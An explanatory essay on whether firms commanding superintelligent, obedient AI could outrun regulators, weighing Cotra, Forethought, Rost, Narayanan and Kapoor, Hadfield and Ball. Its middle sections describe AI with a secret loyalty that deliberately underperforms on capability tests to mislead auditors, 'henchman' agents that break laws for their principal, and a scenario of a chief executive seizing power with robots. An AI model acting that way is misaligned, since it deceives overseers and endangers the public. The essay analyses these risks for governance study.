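# Do past gaps between regulators and industry understate the gap with firms that command superintelligent AI?

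## The argument and the terms it uses

Regulators have often known less than the firms they oversee. According to one argument in AI governance, that record is a poor guide to firms that command superintelligent AI. Past firms could understand only what their staff understood, so regulators could catch up, but a firm with obedient superintelligent AI could widen its lead indefinitely.

Regulators already know less than the firms they oversee, for ordinary reasons. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Montreal research institute Mila, von Knebel attributes the gap in AI to public budgets that are small beside industry's research spending, private salaries that draw technical staff away, and intellectual property rights that keep proprietary information out of reach. The gap exists in older industries too. Boeing lobbied for decades to certify its own aircraft, and von Knebel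 partly blames that arrangement for the 737 MAX disasters, because the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air-safety regulator, missed critical safety problems. But another aeronautical engineer could have understood the aircraft. The dispute is over whether human experts could similarly understand the work of a firm where AI, not people, does the best thinking.

### Two kinds of gap

An *information gap* exists when a firm has facts that the regulator lacks but could understand if it saw them. For example, the managers of a factory that discharges waste at night know what the waste contains, and an inspector could find out by taking a sample.

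COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, is a documented case of an information gap in the courts. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld its use in sentencing in 2016, on condition that judges receive warnings about its opacity and limits. Its developer claimed trade-secret protection for how it works. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that COMPAS is a simple statistical model, so secrecy was the only obstacle to understanding it. The court could not compel disclosure, so an information gap can last a long time even when one document would close it. Researchers still found ways to test the program's predictions, which were no better than those of untrained volunteers with minimal information.

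An *expertise gap* exists when a regulator could not fully interpret the facts even if it had all of them. Most legislators, for example, could not judge a central bank's models and forecasts unaided, even if they received every one. Rost treats this gap as real but manageable. With the help of staff economists, legislators can see whether the bank is meeting its inflation target, question its officials about their reasoning, and replace its leadership.

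The two gaps call for different remedies. Disclosure rules close an information gap, but they may do nothing for an expertise gap or even make it worse, because firms can overwhelm a regulator with complex material, as von Knebel notes. Either gap can also bring what economists call *unawareness*, which means not knowing that a possibility exists, as opposed to being unsure which of several known possibilities holds. For example, an inspector who is unsure whether a tank leaks can test it, but won't know to ask about a tank they have never heard of.

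Some ignorance about AI belongs under neither heading, because the firms share it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, separates "information asymmetries" from gaps in scientific understanding. Developers know what data they trained on and how a model did on internal tests, and often keep this to themselves. But researchers, including the developers' own, often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. A regulator's ignorance about AI is therefore a bad measure of the firm's lead, since it includes things the firm doesn't know either.

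### Superintelligent, and obedient

*Superintelligent AI* is AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual task, though usage varies. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people, and reserves "superintelligence" in the strict sense for systems that vastly exceed all humans. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower threshold, discussing AI agents that do any computer-based task as competently as a human expert.

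The difference in bar matters here. A firm with a million expert-level agents would have an enormous staff, but an outside expert with enough time could still follow any single piece of the work. With superintelligent AI that assurance goes. (It does not follow that nobody could check the work. People can often check what they could not have produced, and how far that extends is a separate question.)

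*Obedient AI* reliably does what the people in command of it want, whatever their aims. The idea goes back to what the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls "intent alignment". *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) quotes his definition, that an aligned system "is trying to do what H wants it to do", where H is a human, and adds that the relation is *de dicto*. The system aims at whatever H wants, so its target changes when H's aims do, and it need not care about the particular things H wants. The definition of obedience used here is stricter than Christiano's, since the system must succeed as well as try.

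An obedient AI may be safe for the person giving the orders without being safe for others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that a fully aligned system will work towards bad outcomes if the people it serves have thoughtless or malicious goals. Solving the technical problem of control therefore leaves open the governance question of who can hold those people to the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loyal AI agent. They call an agent loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and according to the principal's instructions. A law-following agent is loyal but refuses illegal orders, while an "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal. A henchman would not break laws carelessly. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would put the cargo at risk. The law restrains such an agent only so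 far as the principal expects detection and a penalty, and a regulator facing an information gap or an expertise gap is bad at detecting violations.

A law-following agent is not fully obedient, because it refuses illegal orders. Building such agents might solve the problem, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), a law article, cautions that keeping today's agents within the law is already hard and that scaling existing methods to faster and smarter systems may be intractable.

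### The five premises

With those terms fixed, the argument runs as follows.

1. What its own staff could know and do set the limit on a past firm's lead.
2. A regulator able to hire similar people could therefore catch up.
3. Superintelligent, obedient AI removes that limit for whoever commands it.
4. The regulator will not have equal AI.
5. So the lead lasts and widens.

The first two premises are claims about history, and history may not support them. The words "able to hire" matter a good deal in premise 2, given what von Knebel reports about pay. Governments can work around the pay problem by borrowing staff from industry (a Canadian exchange programme aims to bring 50 outside leaders into the public service), setting up expert panels, and running "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms try out products under supervision and officials learn from the trials. All of these methods bring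 people, or what they know, into government.

Premise 3 would cut off that supply. If the firm's lead rests on work that only its AI can do, the regulator gains little by hiring the firm's chief scientist, who may understand the work no better than the regulator's own staff. For the same reason, the argument depends on the AI being obedient as well as intelligent. The firm's executives could not follow the AI's work either, so if they also could not direct it, they would be in roughly the regulator's position. If it obeys them, they can benefit from knowledge that no one at the firm has.

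Premise 4 is a prediction about commerce and policy. Present practice gives it some support, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer the public. *Internal deployment* means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before release or without it. *Could a company overpower nations*, a post on the advanced AI blog Planned Obsolescence, describes a more extreme case in which a company does not sell its most advanced AI to anyone, including the government. The post also floats a legal rule that would make premise 4 false. Companies would have to offer outsiders any model they use internally for sale, and a third party would have to verify compliance.

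Step 5 does not quite follow from the other four, and assessing it requires separating two quantities. The *calendar lag* is how many months after the firm the regulator gets the use of equally capable AI. The *capability lead* is how much more the firm's best AI can do than the best AI the regulator can use. The two are connected by the *doubling time*, which is how long a chosen measure of AI capability takes to double. For a lag of $L$ months and a doubling time of $D$ months, the firm's AI is ahead by a factor of $2^{L/D}$. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of twelve, the factor is about 1.4. If the doubling time falls to two months and the lag stays at six, the factor is 8.

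So premise 4 alone gives a lead, which stays constant if the lag and the doubling time both hold steady. The factor grows only if the regulator falls further behind in months or progress speeds up. Planned Obsolescence relies on progress speeding up. The top companies have been within a few months of one another, but once AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same few months could separate a vastly more powerful system from all its competitors. According to the post, this depends on how fast research accelerates.

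### Larger, permanent, different in kind

People often combine three claims about the gap, but a person can accept any one without the others. The first is that the gap will be *larger* than any between past regulators and firms. The second is that it will be *permanent*, meaning the regulator will never close it. The third is that it will be *different in kind*, meaning the methods that worked on past gaps will stop working however much the regulator spends on them.

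A gap could be huge but last only a year, if the regulator then gets the firm's model. A gap could also be permanent but ordinary. An agency whose salaries always trail industry's will always be somewhat behind, even without superintelligence. And a gap that was different in kind might allow a great deal of harm even if it lasted only six months. Each claim also needs different evidence. Growth rates and access rules bear on how large the gap gets and how long it lasts, but they don't settle whether the old methods would still work.

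Rost gives the most careful account of "different in kind". He argues that theories of government assume *cognitive comparability*, a rough parity of understanding between overseers and those they oversee. He calls an asymmetry "bounded" when that parity survives, as with central banks, and "radical" when it fails. He also separates opacity from incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque when outsiders lack the access or the tools to see it, as with COMPAS, and incomprehensible when they could see all of it and still not follow it. He argues that only incomprehensible reasoning does structural damage to legitimate government.

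For Rost, an asymmetry becomes radical when the overseer can no longer judge performance independently well enough for the usual checks to work. He sets no sharp threshold between bounded and radical, so a gap that keeps growing may become radical without a clear moment of change. "Different in kind" is therefore partly a matter of size. Rost is writing about an AI that itself holds public authority, though, so his argument applies only partly to a firm that commands one. He notes, for example, that replacing personnel has no analogue when the agent is not a person, but a firm still has directors, and a court can summon them.

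None of the five premises contains the claim about kind. Concluding from a lasting lead that a firm is beyond the reach of regulation requires a further assumption, that a regulator must understand a firm to restrain it.

### Where the rival views part from it

Those who think past experience still applies do not all reject the same step.

- Some deny premise 1, on the ground that secrecy, money and political influence kept past firms ahead more than their staff's knowledge did.
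- Some deny premise 2, because regulators seldom caught up by hiring and governed by other means.
- Those who expect AI to spread as earlier technologies did deny premise 3, since experiments, factories and customers would go on limiting what any firm could do with its AI.
- Those who would give government the same models deny premise 4.
- Those who expect progress to slow, or lagging developers to catch up, deny step 5.
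- Advocates of law-following AI would change premise 3 by making the AI refuse some of its commander's orders.
- And some could grant all five and deny the added assumption, holding that a regulator can inspect, license, fine or shut down a firm whose work it does not understand.

The argument applies only to a firm whose AI is both superintelligent and obedient, and no such firm exists today. No company commands AI that greatly exceeds the best experts in nearly every intellectual task, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended. If superintelligent AI arrived without obedience, the danger would be the other one that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe, in which the system pursues aims its designers never intended. The firm would have lost control of it along with everyone else.

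## The case that superintelligent AI would open a new kind of gap

The fear that governments will fall behind AI firms for good predates much of the current argument about superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection AI, and his co-author wrote in *The AI power paradox* (2023) that "if governments do not catch up soon, it is possible they never will." The gap they described was a familiar one, an information gap made worse by slow legislation. They argued that AI was moving too fast for lawmakers, since European rules for internet platforms had taken a decade or more to arrive, and that the leading companies guarded their computing power and algorithms, so only those companies understood most of what they were building. They acknowledged that this gap might not last, because cheap open-source models could let smaller developers overtake the leaders.

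In more recent versions of the case, AI also does the research needed to improve AI, which would stop the smaller developers from catching up.

### From a few months' lead to a vast one

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, makes this argument in the Planned Obsolescence post on whether a company could overpower nations. She begins with the claim that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Developers already rely on AI to patch software flaws quickly enough, because AI can now find so many. If AI makes fraud subtler and much more frequent, auditors may need AI to catch it.

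That dependence is tolerable while buyers have a choice. Cotra describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable, so an agency that distrusted one company's AI could check it with another's. She thinks that choice might disappear in an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, she gave a rough estimate that once AI has automated AI research, progress that would otherwise have taken ten, twenty or thirty years might take a year or two, or even six months. If a company made ten years' progress in one year, a three-month lead over a rival would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

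At that point, according to Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post, human institutions and every other company's AI might be hopelessly inadequate against the leading company's AI. Cotra writes that we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". Police and armed forces would depend on the company they most needed protection from. If that company's AI obeyed its chief executive rather than the normal chain of command, Cotra writes, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the US government. A company that kept its best AI to itself could also use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

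Well before any of that, a regulator would struggle to audit the leading firm. It would have to use either that firm's AI, which obeys the firm, or someone else's, which might miss whatever the firm wanted to hide.

A firm that far ahead could also hide its lead. Cotra gave 80,000 Hours the example of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which the leading company keeps its best systems to itself and sells products only slightly better than its competitors'. A regulator who compared the products on sale would conclude that the race was close. Cotra would like companies to publish their best internal test scores about every three months, regardless of what they release, but she doubts that scores alone would alarm anyone. Scores on any given test rise and then flatten near the top, and she would not take perfect scores on the tests available at the time as proof that a system threatened the world.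 The clearest sign would be that the company was making discoveries faster than before, but she says this sign would come very late. She also does not expect a government office of 10 or even 50 people to interpret such evidence quickly and confidently enough to raise the alarm, so she would rather companies published it for outside scientists to debate.

This case depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), whose authors include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, finds preliminary evidence that it could, and expects AI to automate most AI research within a few years. Its evidence includes a figure from Anthropic, which said that in August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development under only high-level supervision, up from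 1% in March. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report on the paper, repeats this figure and lists factors that could slow or prevent the loop, including limited computing hardware and diminishing returns to research.

Researchers who work on automating AI research disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which draws on interviews with 25 of them from companies and universities. Cotra also hedges, claiming only "a good chance" that a company a few months ahead would end up with vastly more powerful AI.

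Her comparison with the police is open to another doubt, because police also stop fast cars with radios and roadblocks, and an overseer with weaker AI might have similar means against stronger AI.

Keeping several companies level with one another would preserve the buyer's choice, but Cotra thinks a tighter race leaves each company less slack to make its AI safe. She leans instead towards legal rules on who may use a company's internal models and whom those models obey.

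### How the best AI could end up with a few people

Cotra's argument holds only if one company pulls ahead and keeps the benefit to itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought research report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how that might happen. The report is about how a small group could seize a state. Evading a regulator is much easier than that, so the report's account of exclusive access is relevant here even to readers who find the coups far-fetched.

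They expect fewer companies to stay at the frontier. An estimate they cite put the cost of the largest training run above a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and few organisations can pay that. The first company to automate its research might then leave the others behind. With a large enough lead it could buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotage them. Governments might also merge the leading projects in the name of security. (A merger of that kind would give the best AI to the state, which is a different problem from a firm outrunning its regulator, although the agency that does the regulating might still not get to use it.)

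The leading company would have legitimate reasons not to share all its AI's capabilities. Forethought expects developers to withhold the most powerful ones, such as advanced hacking, for safety reasons, and to release less dangerous ones only after a delay. That delay would leave outsiders further behind as progress accelerated, so even a cautious company could widen the gap. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in April that the maker of one of the latest models already considered it too powerful to release to the public.

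Access could narrow inside the company as well. At the time of the Forethought report, many employees could use the newest models, including versions with few safety restrictions. The report predicts that companies will restrict this access as the models become more dangerous, but a chief executive could demand an exemption, for example by arguing that restrictions and monitoring made them less productive. Once AI can do the research, the human researchers who needed access may no longer work there. The regulator would then lose the people most likely to tell it what models the company had.

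Those who still had access could hide what their systems could do. In April 2025, when Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar were writing, no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. A year later, Axios reported that the US federal government still required no transparency from AI companies. However, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both aim for transparency.

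Disclosure rules might not be enough if the model itself helped conceal what it could do. Forethought describes AI that appears to serve everyone but has a "secret loyalty" to one person. That person could tell it to do badly on capability tests so that outsiders would underestimate it. Auditors might miss such a loyalty, even though detecting it may be no harder in principle than planting it. They might have weaker AI than the company, and the company might not let them see the model's internals or its training data.

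In one of the report's scenarios, a company automates AI development and then physical work, replaces all its employees, raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and robots. The government has the legal authority to break up the company as a monopoly, but it acts too late. When it tries, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, uses them against key officials and takes power.

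No regulator has dealt with a company that commands superintelligent AI. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no company today earns as much as 1% of world GDP. Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of AI workers around the clock, if each uses computation as efficiently as a human brain.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think early countermeasures could reduce the risk of coups to very low levels. They recommend that developers make AI's strategic and general intellectual abilities public where possible, or else give outsiders, including regulators, the same access as the company's own executives. On their account, exclusive access depends partly on decisions that companies and governments have yet to make. Exclusive access could create a very large gap, but a rule on sharing might close it.

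### An ability the regulator does not know about

A regulator can also fall behind the companies it regulates while keeping all its powers. Suppose it can veto any deal a company proposes to its customers. Everyone can see the deal's table of payoffs, which depend on what the company does, what the customer does and the state of the world. Everyone knows the odds of each state, but nobody knows in advance which will occur. The regulator predicts how the two sides would act by finding the *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of choices in which neither side could gain by changing only its own choice. It vetoes the deal if the customer would lose on average in any of them.

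Now suppose that the company's AI can work out the state before the company acts, and that neither the customer nor the regulator knows this. The regulator reads the same table and has the same veto, but the company is playing a different game from the one the regulator assessed, so some of the deals that pass will leave customers worse off.

An invented example makes this concrete. Two states are equally likely, the customer simply buys, and the company chooses between two actions.

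| | State 1 | State 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | company 6, customer −1 | company −2, customer 5 | company 2, customer 2 |
| Action B | company −4, customer 5 | company 6, customer −3 | company 1, customer 1 |

A company that does not know the state picks A, which earns it 2 on average, compared with 1 for B. The customer also gains 2 on average, so the regulator approves. A company that knows the state picks A in state 1 and B in state 2. It earns 6 every time, while the customer's average is $\tfrac{1}{2}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-3) = -2$. The two averages add up to 4 in either case, so the company's knowledge here moves 4 from the customer to the company without creating any new value.

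A regulator who knew of the ability would assess the second game and refuse the deal. The harm comes from the regulator not knowing one fact, so this is an information gap. A trader with an illegal tip could exploit customers in much the same way. The regulator might not even need to learn about the AI, because records of past deals would show customers losing 2 on average when the regulator had expected them to gain 2.

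The regulator could also assess every deal as though the company knew the state. That would protect customers from this trick, but if the company did not in fact know it, the rule would block a deal worth 2 to each side.

Someone who thinks superintelligence would open a new kind of gap can reply that the company would have many such abilities. Its AI's inferences would be easier to conceal than a paid informant, and the AI might do things no outsider would think to ask about. A regulator who had corrected for one ability could keep approving deals that exploited another.

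### When the overseer cannot follow the reasoning

Disclosure would have been enough in that game, but Rost is concerned with cases in which the overseer could see everything and still not understand it. He argues that three of the main tests of acceptable government each depend on cognitive comparability, and that nobody has needed to state this assumption because it has always held.

The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if it has a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, and citizens who cannot follow a justification cannot tell whether it is acceptable. For Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already had good reason to do. This test is easier to apply because people need only judge the authority's track record. Rost thinks it is the most promising defence of rule by a superintelligent AI, but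 he sees two difficulties. The AI's actions may change the world so much that nobody can say what would have happened without them. The AI could also foresee which measures people would judge it by, and shape them. Checking whether those measures still track what people care about might then require abilities the overseers lack.

To analyze accountability, Rost uses a scheme from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which an accountable institution lets outsiders see its reasoning, has to justify its decisions to a forum, and faces penalties for doing badly. The first two checks are of little use if the outsiders and the forum cannot follow the reasoning or the justifications. Rost considers penalties the most workable of the three, provided the AI cannot evade them.

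Rost takes the republican test, freedom from domination, from the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this view, people are unfree if someone has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if whoever holds it is benevolent and never uses it. Citizens avoid domination when they can contest and override those in power. Rost adds that a legal right to override is not enough if people lack the practical ability to use it. The usual republican remedy is to reform the institution by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials, but this does not remove the domination if it comes from the difference in ability itself.

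At present these checks can make up for one another. For example, a central bank that explains itself poorly still has to answer to the legislature. Rost expects that to end when the difference in ability becomes radical, because overseers have to be able to evaluate what is going on to understand a justification, judge performance or contest a decision. When they can no longer do so, all the checks weaken together, and strengthening one on paper doesn't compensate for the others. This is the best reason given for calling the new gap different in kind as well as larger.

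The argument has a weak point, which Rost partly concedes. If the AI's reasoning were merely opaque, better tools for inspecting it could solve the problem of public justification. He expects it to be truly incomprehensible, because an AI that had to reason only in ways people can follow would lose its advantage. That does not always follow, because the advantage may lie in the search. A mathematician may spend years finding a proof that colleagues can check in a week. Rost also responds to the charge that he rigged the result by applying democratic standards to something he defines as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same standards produce mixed results when applied to existing institutions.

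Some of these tests apply better than others to a private firm that commands an AI, as opposed to Rost's governing AI. Rawls's requirement applies least well, since a company does not owe every citizen a justification for its business decisions. It would apply if police and armies came to depend on the company, as Cotra fears. It also applies to the regulator, which is a public body. An agency that licensed a product because of an argument it could not follow would have no reasons of its own to give the public.

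The accountability problem partly applies to firms that command superintelligent AI. Executives who testify before a legislature may be able to offer only an explanation that their AI wrote. Penalties are more promising than in Rost's case because a court can fine or imprison executives, but someone must first establish what the firm did.

Pettit's test applies with little change, because it concerns the capacity to interfere, whoever has it. Cotra makes a similar complaint, that a private company should not have the power of a nation state. The objection would hold even if the AI were obedient, since the people giving it orders would have the same uncontrolled capacity. Rost assumes an AI that at least tries to carry out its mandate, so the failures he describes do not depend on the AI rebelling. He also expects checks to weaken together not only in his extreme case but wherever an AI system's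 ability outgrows that of its overseers faster than tools for interpreting it can improve.

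## The case that past experience still applies

People who think the old methods of regulation will still work disagree about why. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even very capable AI would give a firm much power by itself. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy researcher Dean Ball accept that AI companies are well ahead of government, but they think private regulators equipped with AI could do much better. A person could also accept that no regulator, public or private, will keep up and still expect the law to remain effective, because states have never relied on knowing more than the people they govern.

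### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to have large effects, but over decades, and they think the lessons of earlier technologies will still hold. They reject premise 3, that superintelligent AI would free a firm from the limits on earlier firms.

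Narayanan and Kapoor separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their tools and knowledge let them alter the planet's climate, which their ancestors could not do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them, and they call "superintelligence", as usually conceived, incoherent. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing, but they think society can control whether those capabilities turn into power.

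Putting a new method to use usually takes a long time. Someone has to turn it into a product, people have to choose to use it, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around it. Electricity brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

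Development is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. But this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Some knowledge can come only from experiments on people, such as drug trials, and societies limit how fast those can be scaled up, so even a firm with superintelligent AI would have to wait for the results.

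On this view a regulator doesn't need to match the firm's AI, because it can decide whether the firm may use some of the AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the self-driving company Cruise, which lost its licence. They think this was a big part of why it fell behind Waymo, a more cautious rival. They concede that regulators have been slow to act on social media, where harms are much harder to trace to a product.

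Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that chance affects human affairs too much for anyone to predict them very well. They think trained teams with simple tools already forecast elections about as well as the available data allow. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat such teams at forecasting geopolitical events, or beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a firm's AI could not foresee a regulator's every move or talk its officials into neglecting their duty. Because their prediction about persuasion is limited to acts against self-interest, they give little weight to tests in which an AI gets people to donate a small bonus to charity, since people often donate anyway.

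Scott Alexander, one of the writers of the *AI 2027* scenario, objected that there is no evolutionary reason for people to be as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that they mean people with tools, and that the limit moves as better data arrive. By that reasoning, a firm could out-forecast a regulator with equally clever staff if it had private data on what millions of people ask its AI. But that would be an ordinary information gap, which disclosure might close.

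Rapid progress in AI has not changed their minds. They wrote in the September 2025 guide that a breakthrough announced the next day would be no reason to doubt their view, because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They argue that even AI that improved itself would not become superintelligent, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems' design. Narayanan made the same point in remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly.

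In a footnote to the guide, however, they acknowledged that their thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI began to improve itself. They thought researchers were "nowhere close" to that. That judgement looks less secure now that AI does about a quarter of Anthropic's research by the company's own count, although people still direct the work. Narayanan (2026) stated the caveat more prominently in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, where he called the framework "correct and useful unless/until there's a discontinuity". He also explained why he was not very worried about self-improving AI.

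The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that slow effects at first do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. A more serious problem is that Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have AI, whereas the regulator's problem is a gap between two groups of people with unequal AI. They recognise the danger of a company so powerful that its mistakes could bring down civilisation, and they recommend competition and open models to prevent it. That policy would make premise 4 false if it worked, but it is no reason to think the premise is false already.

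A firm might also benefit greatly from its AI before anyone else adopts it. For example, it could use AI to hide a defect from an inspector, and no customer would have to redesign a factory first. The case for AI as normal technology fails if a firm can get what it wants this way, without going through steps that other people control.

### Private regulators with AI of their own

Hadfield (2026) rejects the "normal technology" label for AI in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. Earlier regulators could buy a car and crash it, or read the patent, and public science helped them predict how the machine would behave. Most knowledge about advanced AI models sits inside private companies, and no established science predicts what the models will do. Governments therefore struggle to write detailed rules and leave much of that work to industry, which then decides how much risk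 the public should bear.

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a remedy in 2019 called *regulatory markets*. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as self-driving cars having fewer accidents than human drivers. It then licenses several private regulators, and each works out its own technical requirements for achieving those outcomes. Every AI company covered by the law has to sign up with one of them and meet its requirements. The private regulators compete for customers by being cheaper or less burdensome, but one that fails to deliver the government's outcomes can lose its licence and therefore all its customers.

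American securities dealers already answer to a private regulator, FINRA, which works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. But FINRA has no competitors, and the Commission does not judge it by outcomes. Hadfield wants competition because she thinks regulating AI will require new inventions, including AI that regulates AI. Investors could fund that work, so the overseers' budgets would no longer depend on politicians. This could avoid the pay problem in premise 2. Her proposal also challenges premise 4, since the overseers would have their own AI, although it might not equal the firm's.

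Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, builds on this idea but makes it voluntary. A developer that opts in must meet a private body's safety and security standards and pass a yearly audit. In exchange, the developer is protected from lawsuits for damages by people harmed when a customer misuses its AI, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To discourage developers from all choosing the most lenient body, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified.

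Ball also doubts government, but unlike von Knebel he does not stress hiring, because the British and American AI Safety Institutes had by most accounts recruited capable people. He worries more that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology. He thinks nobody could have governed the internet without using it, and that the same will be true of AI.

Ball also expects Congress to underfund even an agency that both parties support. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces American export controls on AI chips, yet when Ball wrote, it had outdated computer systems and faced a possible budget cut. Other industries that AI threatens, such as healthcare, education and the law, would also lobby a single AI regulator, and they might push for rules that make AI less useful.

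Ball expects information gaps between overseers and firms to persist but to be smaller than with a government regulator. Hadfield doesn't promise that overseers would know as much as the firms either, but says a government can judge results without knowing how a private regulator achieved them. That is plausible for car accidents, which officials can count, but less so for another of her examples, that an AI model should not make it more likely that terrorists could develop a bioweapon. If all goes well, there will be no attacks to count, so the government would have to judge the private regulator's tests, which again requires expertise. Hadfield says the integrity of this regulatory model depends entirely on the government's ability to regulate the private regulators.

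A firm with superintelligent AI would pose a further problem if no one else had a model as good. The private regulators would then face the choice Cotra described, between relying on the AI of the firm they were inspecting and using a weaker one. More investment would not solve this unless the regulators could build an equal model, a law made the firm share its own, or weaker AI turned out to be good enough to check stronger AI.

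Ball's incentive would fade too if a firm kept its best AI to itself, because his legal protection covers misuse by customers and there would be no customers to misuse it. Hadfield's version is compulsory, so it doesn't have this weakness. Ball designed his proposal for the transition to advanced AI and thinks a quite different regime may have to follow. Private regulation would fail if the leading firm got so far ahead that nobody else could supply the overseers' tools, or if the government could not tell a good private regulator from a bad one.

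### Authority without superior knowledge

Judges who could not design an aircraft still decide cases about crashes, after hearing experts from both sides. Legislatures pass laws on medicine and banking, though few of their members could practise either. People have to obey these decisions because of the office that made them and the officials who enforce them, whether or not the judge is cleverer than the defendant. Someone who takes this view of the state can accept all five premises, including a permanent lead, and deny only the added assumption that a regulator must understand a firm to restrain it.

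Some legal rules reduce how much a court needs to know. As mass-produced goods spread in the twentieth century, American courts began to apply *strict liability*, which makes a manufacturer pay for certain harms whether or not its engineers took enough care, so the court does not have to decide if they did. Similarly, a court might not need to follow an AI's reasoning to make a firm pay for harm the AI caused, provided someone could show that the AI caused it. A licensing authority can go further and refuse permission until the firm proves that its product is safe.

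Hadfield comes close to this view in another proposal. She would require developers to register their most advanced models and tell the government how large the models are, what data they were trained on, which tests the developer ran and what it knows of the risks. The models would not have to pass any test to be registered. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model's registration was valid, much as employers check that a job applicant may legally work in the country. If a serious danger emerged, the government could suspend the registration, and buyers would have to stop using the model.

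Hadfield proposes a similar register for AI agents, so that people could check an agent before doing business with it. Officials with good grounds for alarm could use this "off-switch" even if they could not explain how the model worked. She thinks governments can't regulate what they can't see, so she also wants the registry's staff to build expertise.

Ball thinks authority without expertise is dangerous. He warns that if the United States leaves AI to lawsuits, judges and juries with no special knowledge of it will write the first real standards, and what those standards address will depend on which cases happen to reach court. He blames expanded liability for an insurance crisis in the 1980s, when vaccine makers, day-care providers and even towns could not afford coverage or could not get it.

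A defender of authority could answer that this example supports their case. The courts had power over industries whose work they could not have done themselves, and Ball's complaint is that they used it badly. But his complaint does show why knowledge matters, since a regulator that can stop a firm but can't tell when it should will sometimes stop useful work and sometimes let harm through.

The case from authority fails if a firm can defy an order or hide the conduct that would justify one, or if the state depends on the firm too heavily to risk enforcing its own rules. Hadfield's off-switch shows the problem of concealment on a small scale, because it works through buyers and so would do little to restrain a model that a developer used only in-house.

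### Where these positions conflict

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect any firm to gain a lead large enough to put it beyond ordinary control, while Hadfield and Ball think AI companies already have a serious lead that government can't close by itself. Both sides like the idea of competing regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor want several so that society doesn't depend on one institution getting everything right, while Hadfield wants them to compete to build better tools.

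They also disagree about what to regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly regulate how people use AI, with exceptions such as transparency rules for developers. Hadfield thinks governments may need to regulate the models directly, as they regulate the electricity supply as well as the appliances that run on it. Ball prefers to regulate the companies. He argues that if AI agents could commit 10,000 frauds in a day and the developer had little duty to prevent them, the police could not cope by pursuing each one.

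Narayanan and Kapoor warn that requiring licences to build powerful AI would reduce competition, which could give a few companies the lead that others fear. They prefer to make powerful AI widely available, but admit that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course.

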